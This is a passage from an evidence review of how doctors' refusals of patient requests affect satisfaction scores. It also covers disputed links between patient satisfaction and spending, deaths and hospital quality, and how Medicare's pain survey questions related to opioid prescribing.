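Jerant, Fenton and colleagues (2018) conducted the most detailed study, using the same 1,319 visits to 56 family physicians in northern California as the study of how many surveys a reliable score needs. I.M. Matters' *Denial of some patient requests, but not others* (2017) reports that patients made requests at 68% of visits and that doctors granted 1,441 of 1,691 requests (85%).

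The researchers ranked patients by satisfaction and compared those whose doctors refused their requests with those whose doctors granted them, adjusting for health, personality and other differences. The table gives the results in percentile points. The last column comes from *When Physicians Say No* (Magnan, Franks and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that used the same data but counted slightly fewer requests.

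| Request refused | Change in satisfaction rank | 95% margin of error | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug (other than antibiotics or pain medication) | −20 | −30 to −11 | 40 |
| Referral to a specialist | −20 | −31 to −9 | 26 |
| Pain medication | −11 | −20 to −2 | 48 |
| Laboratory test | −9 | −18 to −1 | 42 |
| Imaging, such as an X-ray | not significant | | 48 |
| Other test | not significant | | 14 |
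| Antibiotic | not significant | | 10 |

These percentiles rank patients, not doctors, by satisfaction. A patient who would otherwise be in the middle drops to about the 30th percentile if the doctor refuses a referral.

The satisfaction scale combined six CAHPS questions, four of which ask whether the doctor explained things clearly, knew the patient's history, showed respect and spent enough time. Patients' displeasure at being refused therefore affects surveys of patient experience too, although the combined scale can't show which answers changed.

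Some of that displeasure may be justified. Nobody checked whether the refusals were medically right, and a patient denied a needed referral has good reason to give a low rating. Patients also decided what counted as a refusal. In the follow-up, Magnan and colleagues included requests that patients said the doctor had ignored or only partly met. A doctor who listens badly could therefore have many recorded refusals without ever candidly declining a request.

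### Why refusing an antibiotic seemed to cost nothing

The simplest explanation for the antibiotic result is that there were only ten refusals. Patient ranks from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29 points. The average of ten such ranks has a standard error of 29 ÷ √10, or about 9 points, so a drop would have to reach roughly 18 points to be statistically significant. The same arithmetic comes close to the published margins for the other requests. Refusing an antibiotic could have lowered ratings as much as refusing pain medication without the study detecting it.

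This explanation works less well for imaging. Doctors refused it 48 times, enough for a drop of about 9 points to have been significant. An editor's note accompanying the study, quoted by I.M. Matters, calls it "no coincidence" that antibiotics and imaging were the exceptions. Choosing Wisely, a campaign by medical societies against low-value care, and similar efforts had prepared doctors to refuse these requests. The doctors certainly had practice refusing imaging. They refused it as many times as pain medication, although patients asked for it little more than half as often.

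Campaigns may also have persuaded patients that antibiotics don't cure colds, but that probably wasn't the main reason, because many patients elsewhere in the country still minded being refused them.

### Where patients did mark doctors down

Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, led by Martinez, studied 8,437 video or phone visits for respiratory infections with 85 doctors at an American telemedicine company. Two thirds of the visits ended with an antibiotic. According to Healthcare Dive, 91% of patients who got an antibiotic gave the top rating, compared with 86% who got some other drug and 72% who got no prescription. Prescribing another drug, perhaps a cough medicine, therefore closes almost three quarters of the gap between an antibiotic and nothing. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes a similar link between antibiotics and high ratings in more than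 12,000 children's telemedicine visits.

The pattern also held across doctors in the Cleveland study. Their antibiotic prescribing rates ranged from 19% to 90% of visits, and those who prescribed more had higher ratings (a correlation of 0.41). NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018), a blog post by an infectious disease specialist, notes that no doctor in the lower half for prescribing scored above the 75th percentile for satisfaction. Nearly all those above the 90th percentile prescribed antibiotics at more than three quarters of visits.

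The effect was much smaller at Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan with its own network of doctors. *Low-Value Antibiotic Prescribing and Clinical Factors Influencing Patient Satisfaction* (Sharp et al., 2017) examined 5,169 visits for acute sinusitis, for which antibiotics are usually unnecessary. Patients gave scores of at least 9 out of 10 for 79.5% of visits with an antibiotic prescription and 75.4% of visits without one. After adjustment, the difference was barely statistically significant.

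The effect was also small in England, but it mattered for rankings. Across 7,800 general practices, those that prescribed more antibiotics scored higher on satisfaction in the national patient survey. A practice that prescribed 25% fewer antibiotics would be expected to score only 0.5 to 1% lower, but fall 3 to 6 percentile places. Because the comparison is between practices, it can't show that the dissatisfied patients were the ones who went without antibiotics. Doctors who prescribe freely may also be more accommodating in other ways.

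In all these studies, patients who got antibiotics may have differed in some other way, such as having worse symptoms. Trials avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. The NEJM post cites one that compared an immediate antibiotic with a delayed one and with none. Patients in the immediate group were more likely to be very satisfied, though they recovered no better. The *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* looked at delayed prescriptions, which patients are meant to use only if they don't improve. Two British studies found lower satisfaction with delayed prescriptions, though the difference was significant in only one. Studies in New Zealand and Spain found no significant difference.

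Refusing an antibiotic probably lowers ratings, and the California study was probably too small to detect this. The size of the drop depends heavily on the setting.

### Which patients mind

Telemedicine patients usually talk to a stranger, which may be one reason they react so strongly. In the 182 visits where patients reported a refusal, Magnan and colleagues found that patients seeing their usual doctor were 12 percentile points more satisfied than those seeing another doctor. Patients of senior doctors were also about 12 points more satisfied than patients of residents, who are still in training. Patients with more than a college degree were 15 points less satisfied than those with a high school education or less. The researchers suggest that highly educated patients may have researched their request and be used to making their own decisions.

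Refusals also lowered ratings more among patients who were skeptical of medicine, by about 7 additional points for each point on a five-point skepticism scale. This may seem odd, because someone who prefers home remedies might be glad to go without a drug. The researchers guess that people who rarely ask doctors for anything care more when they do.

An analysis limited to refusals can't show whether a refusal hurts ratings less when it comes from a familiar doctor, because patients tend to rate their usual doctor higher anyway. Sharp and colleagues found that patients who saw their own doctor had about twice the odds of giving a favorable score, but the gap in scores between those who got an antibiotic and those who didn't was no smaller for them. If anything it was larger, though the figures are too uncertain to be sure. A familiar doctor may still be rated higher than an unfamiliar one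 after a refusal, because her ratings start higher.

Patients' satisfaction may depend more on what they privately hope for than on what they say. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, which covered patients with coughs in several countries, found that 95% were satisfied with their visit. Going without an antibiotic lowered satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for one, not among those who had expected or asked for one. Doctors' guesses about which patients were dissatisfied matched the patients' answers barely more often than chance. A doctor who prescribes to avoid a bad rating will therefore often give the drug to someone who would have been satisfied without it.

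### Whether a good explanation removes the cost

Defenders of patient surveys reply that patients resent refusals that are handled badly, and that doctors who listen and explain don't get lower ratings for refusing. Some evidence supports them. Magnan and colleagues cite earlier work by Paterniti and colleagues in which patients were more satisfied when doctors began a refusal with the patient's concerns than when they refused flatly or gave a purely medical reason.

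Programs to reduce antibiotic prescribing have also done little harm to ratings. In *Implementation of an Antibiotic Stewardship Initiative in a Large Urgent Care Network*, the average rating for respiratory visits fell from 4.4 to 4.3 during the program, and patients who got no antibiotic gave an average of 4.2 both before and during it. In one trial covered by *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care*, 76% of patients whose doctors were trying to prescribe less were at least very satisfied, compared with 63% in the comparison group.

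The strongest evidence for the reply comes from a telemedicine company that trained its doctors to discuss antibiotics, partly through role play. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, analyzed 47,695 rated visits for colds and bronchitis. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at only 15% of these visits. They received five stars from 97.7% of patients who got an antibiotic, 95.6% of those who got another drug and 92.4% of those who got nothing. The gap between patients who got an antibiotic and those who got nothing was about 5 points, compared with 19 in the Cleveland researchers' data.

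Training may explain part of the improvement, but the choice of illnesses and the later date may too, and the company had no untrained doctors for comparison. The doctors also gave 62% of patients some other drug, so patients who were refused one drug often got another. When 95% of all visits earn five stars, a gap of 5 points can still change a doctor's percentile ranking considerably.

Longer visits were associated with better ratings, but much less strongly than antibiotic prescriptions were. Each extra minute multiplied the odds of five stars by 1.03, while an antibiotic multiplied them by 2.56. At that rate, a doctor who refused an antibiotic would need about 32 more minutes to make up the difference, and the average visit lasted nine minutes. The link with time is only a rough association, but telemedicine companies are unlikely to make visits four times as long.

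### Teaching doctors to refuse

Fenton and colleagues tested whether doctors who learn to refuse well keep their ratings, in an experiment with 61 residents at two clinics of the University of California, Davis. Actors played patients who asked for low-value tests, such as a spinal scan for back pain. They then dropped the role and gave a randomly chosen half of the doctors feedback on how they had handled the request. Over the following months, actors made 155 unannounced visits to doctors in both groups and asked for more such tests.

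The training didn't measurably change what the doctors did. *Watchful Waiting Strategy May Reduce Low-Value Diagnostic Testing* (May, Franks and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained doctors ordered the test at 27.3% of these visits and untrained doctors at 25.6%. The trained doctors also didn't use the recommended ways of talking any more often. Yet the actors were more satisfied with them, according to a summary by the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which funded the trial. The training may have improved something the researchers didn't measure, such as tone of voice, or the difference in satisfaction may be due to chance.

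The trial is weak evidence about the defenders' reply. Unlike real patients, the actors were told to accept a refusal if the doctor persisted. In 60 of 101 follow-up questionnaires, doctors said they had suspected that a recent patient was an actor. Doctors also refused most of the tests even without training, which left little room for improvement.

May and colleagues then searched the same visits for ways of refusing that worked. The most promising was watchful waiting, in which the doctor suggests holding off and reconsidering the test if the symptoms persist. Doctors ordered the test at 5 of the 104 visits where they suggested watchful waiting, and at 36 of the roughly 50 where they did not. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers counted a doctor as suggesting watchful waiting only if she advised against having the test now.

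May and colleagues describe a Dutch trial that provides better evidence. Family doctors trained to recommend watchful waiting for unexplained symptoms ordered fewer blood tests, and their patients were no less satisfied and no more anxious. Still, a patient who agrees to wait four weeks for a test the doctor brought up is in a different position from one who came in asking for it. Saying "not yet" is also candid only if the doctor would reconsider. If she already knows she will never order the test, she is delaying the refusal until after the patient fills out the satisfaction survey.

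### A month of surveys

Kaiser sent surveys after about 15% of visits and 18% of patients replied, so a doctor who sees 400 patients in a month would get about 11 replies. At Kaiser, going without an antibiotic lowered the chance of a favorable score by 4.1 percentage points, so she would lose about one favorable score for every 24 refusals among patients who reply. Since only 2.7% of visits produce a reply, she would have to refuse around 900 patients to lose one favorable score, which is more than she sees in two months.

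Other employers survey more patients. The Hospitalist's *Gender and racial biases in Press Ganey patient satisfaction surveys* gives a typical response rate of 16 to 19%, so a practice that surveyed everyone would get about 70 replies a month. If 80% of her patients normally give the top answer, chance alone typically moves her monthly score by about 5 points, or three to four top answers. If a change must be at least that large to be noticeable, the 19-point gap from the Cleveland study would produce one only if about 18 of the 70 replies came from patients she had refused. To get that many, she would have to refuse about 100 patients, a quarter of everyone she sees. With Kaiser's gap, the change would be too small to notice even if all 70 replies came from patients she had refused.

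These averages hide the occasional rating from a furious patient. In Kambam and colleagues' data, 2.4% of patients who got no prescription gave one star, compared with 0.1% of those who got an antibiotic. Kaiser adds a small monthly bonus for scores of 9 or higher. If ten of the doctor's 11 patients give her an average of 9.4 and the last gives her a 1, her average falls to 8.6, and she misses the bonus if her employer counts only that month's replies.

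Over several years, chance variation averages out, leaving a smaller, steadier loss. Patients at the California clinic reported a refusal at about 14% of visits. If a doctor refused twice as often as her colleagues, and each refusal lowered the patient's rating by 10 percentile points (roughly the average in that study, counting the insignificant results as zero), her patients' average rank would be 1.4 points lower. Doctors' averages there were close together, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so she would fall from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. If each refusal lowered the rating by 20 points, she would fall to about the 35th.

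### What doctors say about their own prescribing

Some doctors say they give in more often because of ratings, though the findings above don't show this. Zgierska, Rabago and Miller (2014), in *Impact of patient satisfaction ratings on physicians and clinical care*, analyzed an online survey by a state medical society. Almost half of the doctors who answered believed that pressure for better scores promoted inappropriate care, including needless antibiotics, opioids, tests and hospital admissions. Twenty percent said that someone had threatened their employment over satisfaction data. One doctor would "rather get fired than practice bad medicine", but another admitted to giving "the occasional antibiotic to the frantic mother" who demanded it, and to handing out pain pills he or she would once have refused.

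The survey can't show how common this is. Of about 4,000 members, 155 replied, and only 131 answered the questions about the effects of ratings. The society wrote the questionnaire after members complained about satisfaction scores, and the doctors most annoyed by the scores were probably the most eager to fill it in. More than half of those who replied worked in emergency departments, so the results may not apply to family doctors.

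A doctor's claim that ratings promote bad care in general is an opinion about colleagues, which is easy to give. An admission of having personally prescribed a useless drug is more believable because it is embarrassing, but only a handful of doctors volunteered one. Even they may be wrong about their motives. Doctors gave in to insistent patients long before anyone sent out surveys, because refusing takes time and leads to arguments, so these doctors may be blaming surveys for prescriptions they would have written anyway.

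Many of these doctors knew little about the scores they objected to. Most didn't know their own average, and 30% had seen only results pooled from 20 or fewer surveys. If they did change their prescribing, they were reacting more to fear of a penalty for refusing than to a measured one. An employer could reduce that fear by showing doctors how much a single refusal lowers their scores, but only where the effect is small.

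## Patient ratings, spending, deaths and quality of care: why studies disagree

If some doctors protect their ratings by giving in to patients' requests, their most satisfied patients may be getting more treatment than is good for them. A 2012 study found that satisfied patients were more likely to die, and researchers have argued about the result since. But most studies of hospitals have found that hospitals with satisfied patients give better care.

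### More spending and more deaths among satisfied patients

Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, used a national survey that interviews a representative sample of Americans several times over two years. They divided 51,946 adults who had recently seen a doctor into quarters by their satisfaction in the first year, then looked at their care in the second. They could also check death records for 36,428 of these adults, over an average of 3.9 years.

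| Outcome | Most satisfied quarter, compared with the least satisfied | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total health spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Death rate | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

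These figures allow for differences in age, income, insurance, illness, patients' own ratings of their health and how much care they had used before.

The satisfaction score combined five CAHPS questions. Four asked how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time. The fifth asked patients to rate all their health care from 0 to 10. Defenders of CAHPS therefore can't dismiss the result as being about satisfaction and not patient experience. But the score doesn't measure how often doctors gave patients what they wanted, because none of the questions was about requests.

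Fenton and colleagues suggested that satisfied patients might be receiving more optional care, with its risks and side effects. They cited Medicare research in which patients in regions with more intensive treatment were more satisfied with some aspects of care but died at a higher rate. They also considered whether seriously ill people rely more on their doctors and so appreciate them more, but thought the data counted against this explanation. The satisfied patients rated their own health better than other patients did, and the gap in death rates grew to 44% when they left out patients with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases.

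Overtreatment might explain a small part of the satisfied patients' higher death rate, but it is hard to see how it could explain all of it. About 1% of the patients died each year, so a 26% higher death rate means roughly two extra deaths a year per 1,000 people. The higher odds of admission mean about 12 extra people in the hospital per 1,000. For those admissions to account for the extra deaths, about one in five would have to cause a death. Drugs and outpatient procedures can kill people too, but the satisfied patients' extra care cost only about $400 a year each.

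### Deaths that medicine could not have prevented

Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed the same data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. They separated deaths that good medical care can prevent ("amenable" deaths) from those it can't, such as deaths from end-stage pancreatic cancer. Satisfied patients had a significantly higher rate of non-amenable deaths, but not of amenable ones. This seems like a refutation, because a doctor who is too eager to please should not affect deaths that no doctor could have prevented.

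The reanalysis doesn't show that satisfied patients were any safer from preventable deaths than from others. *Can patients be satisfied to death?* (Hays, 2015), a set of slides by one of the researchers, reports that the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher rate of non-amenable deaths and a 23% higher rate of amenable (preventable) ones. The 23% figure was not significant because only 21% of the 1,287 deaths, or about 270, were amenable. Its p-value of 0.32 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 18% lower to 85% higher.

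Because the two figures are similar, the evidence still leans towards unmeasured illness rather than overtreatment. An illness that the survey failed to measure could easily raise both kinds of death by similar amounts, while overtreatment should have little effect on deaths from pancreatic cancer. But this doesn't rule out overtreatment, because the categories depend on whether care could have prevented a death, not on whether care caused it. A death from a needless operation could therefore fall into either category.

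Xu and colleagues also found that more than half of the patients were in a different satisfaction quartile a year later. Some had probably received better or worse care, but satisfaction was measured with only five questions, so a patient could also change quartiles by answering one of them differently. More than half of the deaths occurred over two years after the survey, so a patient's answers were often a poor guide to her care shortly before she died.

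If care that pleases patients were dangerous, those who were highly satisfied in both years should have been at the greatest risk. According to Hays, their death rate was 9% higher than that of patients who were dissatisfied in both years, but the difference was not statistically significant. This too is weak evidence, because the implied margin of error runs from about 17% lower to 44% higher, which includes the original 26% increase.

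Only one of the five questions, when analyzed separately, had a significant link with deaths. Patients who said their doctors always spent enough time with them had a 17% higher death rate, while those who said their doctors always listened carefully had a 2% lower rate. If five independent questions had no real link with deaths, there would still be about a 23% chance of at least one significant result. If the link with time is real, illness could easily explain it, because doctors may spend longer with sicker patients.

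Other questions in the same national survey gave the opposite result. *Primary Care Attributes and Mortality* (2012) was written by Jerant, Fenton and Franks, three of the four researchers behind the original study. It scored patients' usual source of care on five yes-or-no questions: whether it dealt with new problems, gave preventive care, made referrals, opened at night or on weekends, and consulted the patient about treatment choices. Patients who answered yes to all five had a 21% lower death rate than those who answered no to all five. The difference was similar but no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people with no usual source of care.

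Only one of those questions resembles the communication questions in the satisfaction score. Even so, the two papers' results probably differ because each set of questions identifies a different group of patients, and the groups differ in ways the adjustments don't account for. The results don't justify concluding that a doctor who consults you is safer and one who explains things well is more dangerous.

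### A link that appears only after adjustment

The original team returned to the question with more data in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), which covered 92,952 adults surveyed between 2000 and 2015. Of these, 907 died during their two years in the survey. The team used the same five satisfaction questions and adjusted for other differences between patients in three steps.

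| Adjusted for | Odds of death for the most satisfied quarter, relative to the least satisfied | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, income, education and similar factors | 0.91 | 0.73 to 1.14 |
| The same, plus self-reported health | 1.57 | 1.25 to 1.98 |
| The same, plus smoking, chronic diseases and use of care | 1.59 | 1.26 to 2.02 |

After the first step, satisfied patients were no more likely to die than dissatisfied ones. After the second, which adjusted for health, their odds of dying were 57% higher. Jerant and colleagues see this as evidence that unmeasured illness doesn't explain the link. If satisfied patients died more often because they were sicker, adjusting for health should have made the gap smaller, but the gap appeared only after that adjustment.

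The adjustment could also have created a false link, although this is an inference from how people fill in questionnaires and the study did not test it. Some people give favorable answers about everything, including their doctors and their own health. If such a patient and a more critical one both call their health "good", the first may well be sicker. Comparing patients who report the same health would then mean comparing satisfied patients with dissatisfied patients who are healthier.

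Suppose there are 1,000 satisfied and 1,000 dissatisfied patients, and half of each group are actually ill. Ill patients have a 2% chance of dying and well patients a 0.5% chance, whatever they think of their doctors. Among the satisfied, all 500 well patients and 200 of the ill ones say their health is good. Among the dissatisfied, 300 of the well patients and none of the ill ones say so. All the other patients in both groups say their health is poor.

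| | Satisfied patients who die | Dissatisfied patients who die |
|---|---|---|
| Say their health is good | 0.93% | 0.50% |
| Say their health is poor | 2.00% | 1.57% |
| Everyone | 1.25% | 1.25% |

In this example, satisfaction does not affect anyone's chance of dying. But at each level of self-reported health, a researcher will find more deaths among satisfied patients than among dissatisfied ones.

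In the real data, 25.5% of the most satisfied quarter of patients called their health excellent, compared with 17.0% of everyone else. Jerant and colleagues treat these answers as accurate. If they were, the most satisfied patients should have died less often, but after the first adjustment their odds of dying were only 9% lower, which was not significant. If the researchers are right, something harmful canceled out most of these patients' advantage in health. The simpler possibility is that the advantage was much smaller than their answers suggested.

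The third step can't settle this, because it keeps the adjustment for self-reported health and adds others. A better check would adjust for hospital stays, prescriptions and diagnosed diseases but not for patients' opinions of their own health, and none of the three models does that.

Although adjusting for self-rated health might make satisfaction look harmful when it isn't, leaving it out might create a false benefit. Lis, Patel and Gupta (2015), in *The Relationship between Patient Satisfaction with Service Quality and Survival*, say their earlier research found that more satisfied cancer patients lived longer, but they worried that these patients might simply have felt healthier to begin with.

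Another proposed explanation is that doctors pay more attention to patients who are close to death, and these patients then give them better ratings. Jerant and colleagues reply that the most satisfied patients reported better health, even when the analysis excluded those who died. But only 1% of the patients died, so excluding them could hardly have changed the pattern. Another of their results fits the explanation quite well, since very sick patients seem to be unusually satisfied. After adjustment for other differences, patients who said their health was poor were as likely to be in the top quarter for satisfaction as those in excellent health, and had about 1.6 times the odds of those in good health.

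The link with deaths also appeared only in women. Women were generally less likely to die than men, but this advantage disappeared among the most satisfied patients. The researchers suggest that women may be more exposed to low-value care because they use more health care, but they had not predicted the result and call it speculative. They tested at least seven such differences between groups, and there was roughly a 7% chance that one would look this strong by luck. *Healthcare Experiences Are Associated with Colorectal Cancer Mortality*, a later study of 5,135 older patients, found a link only in some racial groups. Findings like these need to be repeated in new data before anyone bases a theory on them.

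### Hospitals with satisfied patients tend to do better

Most research on hospitals links better patient experience with better care. A 2014 review by Anhang Price and colleagues found no inherent trade-off between the two, and other reviews have reached similar conclusions. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* (Trinh, Fortier and Kain, 2019) summarizes Doyle, Lennox and Bell's 2013 review of 55 studies. Better patient experience went with safer or more effective care in 77% of cases, had no link to it in 22%, and went with worse care in under 1%. These must be percentages of individual comparisons, because one study would be almost 2% of 55.

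Counting comparisons shows which direction the evidence points, but not how strong the links are. In a study of 3,000 hospitals, even a correlation of 0.04 between ratings and quality would be statistically significant, though ratings would explain less than 0.2% of the differences in quality. Counting also gives a study with twenty comparisons twenty times as much weight as a study with one.

The newest large review, *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective* (Addo, Mykletun and Olsen, 2026), covered 220 hospital studies published between 2007 and 2022 and found mostly positive links between patients' experiences and their outcomes. But the outcomes included patient satisfaction itself, and patients who report good experiences can be expected to be satisfied. Of the 220 studies, 144 looked at only a single period, and Addo, Mykletun and Olsen call for more studies that follow patients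 over time and compare their opinions with objective results.

Some individual studies do use objective outcomes, such as deaths and readmissions. Trinh and colleagues report that surgical patients at hospitals with higher satisfaction were less likely to die, including after a complication, and cite another study that linked higher satisfaction to fewer readmissions. Glickman and colleagues found in 2010 that higher satisfaction among heart-attack patients went with closer adherence to treatment guidelines and fewer deaths in the hospital. For major operations such as heart bypasses and hip replacements, Medicare also paid an average of $2,698 less over 30 days at highly rated hospitals, mainly because patients needed less care after they left.

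Some studies find no benefit. Trinh and colleagues cite research by Sequist and colleagues on 373 practice sites and 119 primary care doctors, which found no significant link between patient experience and clinical outcomes. Fenton and colleagues cite work on vulnerable older patients that found no relationship between satisfaction and the technical quality of their care.

Comparisons between hospitals can mislead because patients often choose where to go. A hospital in a rich suburb may have contented patients and few deaths because its patients are healthier and wealthier. *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2017) avoids this problem by comparing Medicare emergency patients who lived in the same ZIP code but were picked up by different ambulance companies (as explained in The Incidental Economist's *Finding the signal in the noise of hospital quality metrics*).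 The companies tended to use different hospitals, so whether a patient ended up at a highly rated one was largely luck.

One study compared patients who went to different hospitals by chance. Those at hospitals with a combined quality score two standard deviations higher had roughly 15% fewer deaths and readmissions. The study also tested satisfaction ratings separately from other measures, and according to a summary by MIT Sloan, all three categories of measure could be used to distinguish better hospitals from worse ones. The strongest predictor was a hospital's own death rate over the previous three years. The 15% is for the combined score, so it doesn't show how much satisfaction ratings predict on their own.

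The ambulance study is the best evidence that measures like these reflect something real about hospitals. But a hospital wouldn't necessarily save lives by raising its ratings, since it could raise them by serving better food.

### Quiet rooms and hidden death rates

The sociologists Cristobal Young and Xinxiang Chen suspected that food and comfort matter a great deal to patient satisfaction. According to Physician's Weekly (2020), they studied 3,180 American hospitals from 2007 to 2010, examining how satisfaction related to medical quality, patient safety and hospitality. They report in their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Patients as Consumers in the Market for Medicine* (2020), that quiet rooms affected satisfaction more than medical quality did. Communication with nurses affected it far more than a hospital's death rate did.

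Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitality trumps care quality in patient surveys, study finds* reports that satisfaction at the hospitals with the highest death rates was only 2 percentage points lower than at those with the lowest. Young told Medical Xpress (2020) that there is "very little awareness that these are essentially Yelp reviews".

That goes a bit far. A bad night's sleep harms a sick person, and good communication from nurses is more than hospitality, because a nurse who explains what a new pill does may prevent a dangerous mistake at home. If researchers count such explanations as hospitality, they will understate how much patients respond to good care.

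Patients also have almost no way of noticing a hospital's death rate. Suppose 2% of patients die at one hospital and 4% at another. That is a large difference in quality, but all four patients in a four-bed room will probably survive at either hospital, and patients who die aren't sent satisfaction surveys. HealthLeaders makes a similar point about treatment in general, most of which happens out of patients' view. Surgical patients, for example, are asleep during the operation.

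Young and Chen's results are compatible with the more favorable hospital studies, because the 2-point difference in satisfaction is in the direction expected from the reviews. Reviewers who count positive links can rightly include it as support for the surveys, and Young and Chen can also rightly call it tiny. A patient choosing a hospital should care more about the size of the difference than its direction, because satisfaction scores are a poor substitute for looking up the death rate when the link is this weak.

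### Comparing patients and comparing hospitals

Much of the disagreement over deaths arises because some studies compare patients and others compare hospitals. As the studies of survey reliability showed, a single rating depends far more on the patient and on chance than on the doctor. When researchers sort individual patients by satisfaction, as in the two national studies of deaths, they mostly separate people with different temperaments and illnesses, and learn little about whether patients of highly rated doctors are more likely to die.

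A hospital's average rating from a thousand patients reflects more of what the hospital does than one patient's rating does. The average can therefore rise with the quality of care even if patients give lower ratings whenever a doctor candidly refuses a request.

Suppose good staffing saves lives and also raises a hospital's top-box score by 5 percentage points. At every hospital, doctors refuse a request from 5% of patients, and each refusal lowers that patient's chance of giving the top answer by 20 percentage points. Refusals then lower every hospital's score by 1 point, so the well-staffed hospitals still score 5 points higher than the others. A researcher would correctly find that hospitals with higher satisfaction scores have better survival, and doctors would also be right that saying no lowers their scores.

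The studies measured different kinds of spending, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Medicare's savings on surgery came from the weeks after an operation, when a good hospital avoids complications that are expensive to treat. Fenton and colleagues looked at a person's total health care spending over a year. Satisfied patients may see their doctors more often and fill more prescriptions. They are also more likely to follow medical advice, so some of their extra spending on drugs may have been good for them.

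The wording of the questions also matters. Patients can say fairly reliably whether anyone explained their medicines before they went home. If such explanations prevent dosing errors, patients who report getting one will be less likely to be readmitted. A 0-to-10 rating of the whole stay includes care that patients couldn't observe, and they may judge it by things like noise in the corridor. Surveys are therefore likely to track quality best when they ask about things that patients can observe and that affect their health, though none of these studies was designed to test this.

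Most low-value care can't be detected from patients' reports or hospital death rates. Suppose a hospital operates on 100 people who need surgery, and three of them die. It then operates on another 100 people who are healthier and don't need surgery, each with a 0.5% risk of dying from the operation. Its overall death rate would be expected to fall from 3% to 1.75%, even though the unnecessary operations put more people at risk of death. Adjusting for how sick patients were would correct some of this, but it still wouldn't show that half of the operations were unnecessary. If the surgeon had told the healthier patients that they didn't need an operation, the hospital's published death rate would have been higher.

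### The missing steps between ratings and deaths

No study here shows that pressure from satisfaction scores has caused any deaths. To show that, researchers would have to find that doctors gave unnecessary treatment because of the scores, and that patients died as a result. The national studies didn't record what patients asked for, whether their treatment was necessary, or whether doctors' pay depended on their ratings.

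The timing doesn't fit well either. The deaths in the first study occurred between 2000 and 2006, before Medicare tied hospital payments to patient surveys. Some health plans already used ratings to set doctors' pay, but the pressure was much weaker than it later became. If pressure from scores were causing the deaths, the link between satisfaction and deaths should probably have grown stronger as the pressure spread. Jerant and colleagues compared the link in 2000–2005 and 2006–2015 and found no significant change, though they could have missed a modest increase because the whole study included only 907 deaths.

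Some evidence supports the first step. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced imaging for new back pain, a common kind of low-value care. Those doctors may have differed from others in ways unrelated to their pay, and a link to unnecessary scans is only weak evidence of a link to deaths.

Hays concludes that improving patient experience does not lead to inappropriate care, but this is also unproven, because the reanalysis had no information on which care was appropriate. It weakens one argument against the surveys but does not show that they are harmless. Neither side of the dispute is neutral. Several people on Hays's side had worked on CAHPS, and the team on the other side has spent years studying how patients' requests lead to unnecessary care.

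Both national studies recommend weaker financial incentives for satisfaction. The better argument for this is the team's finding that patients give lower ratings after some refusals, which holds whether or not satisfaction is linked to deaths. Jerant and colleagues would keep the surveys only to find doctors whose scores are consistently low and who may be burned out or need help with communication. That would pose little risk to a doctor who refuses a few requests, as long as her employer waits for enough replies to tell a lasting problem from a bad month.

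## Opioids and hospital pay: what changes in policy show

Between 2012 and 2019, Medicare began paying hospitals partly for how patients rated their pain care, stopped doing so, rewrote the questions and then removed them. Many doctors believed the payments pushed them to prescribe opioids, strong painkillers such as oxycodone that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. Policy changes like these can help show whether scores affect what doctors do, but these show less than they might have because so much else about opioids was changing in the same years.

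### Three questions about pain

HCAHPS, the national survey of hospital patients, originally had three questions about pain. The first was whether the patient had needed medicine for pain, and 73% said yes, according to figures that Tefera and Lehrman presented for Medicare in 2016. Those who said yes then reported how often their pain was "well controlled" and how often staff did "everything they could to help you with your pain". Medicare began publishing the results in 2008 and added them to its payment formula in October 2012.

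None of the questions mentioned opioids, and a hospital could earn a good score with other drugs or attentive nurses. But when a doctor refuses to prescribe a stronger drug, a patient who knows it exists can truthfully answer that the staff did not do "everything they could."

The HCAHPS survey went only to patients who had stayed at least one night. Many of its angriest critics were emergency physicians, whose hardest arguments about opioids were often with patients they sent home the same day. Those patients never received HCAHPS, though many hospitals sent them private surveys that Medicare didn't control.

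### What the pain score was worth

Pain was one of eight equally weighted parts of the patient survey score, which determined a quarter of a hospital's performance score. In fiscal 2016, 1.75% of a hospital's base payments depended on that performance score. Tefera and Lehrman multiplied these shares:

1/8 × 25% × 1.75% = 0.055% of base payments.

For a hospital with $100 million a year in base payments, that is about $55,000. In fiscal 2017 the share at stake rose to 2%, which made the pain score worth $62,500. The difference between a terrible score and a perfect one could be somewhat larger, because strong hospitals earn back more than Medicare withholds. Patients in pain probably also gave the hospital a lower overall rating, which counted for another eighth. Even if pain alone had determined that rating, the total would only have doubled, to $125,000.

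Tefera and Lehrman concluded that the payment program gave no incentive to prescribe opioids. The incentive was certainly small for a hospital as a whole, but an individual doctor could face a larger one because hospitals were free to base salaries on ratings. In KFF Health News' *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers*, Steve Diaz, the chief medical officer of a Maine hospital, said that basing salaries on ratings was not unusual.

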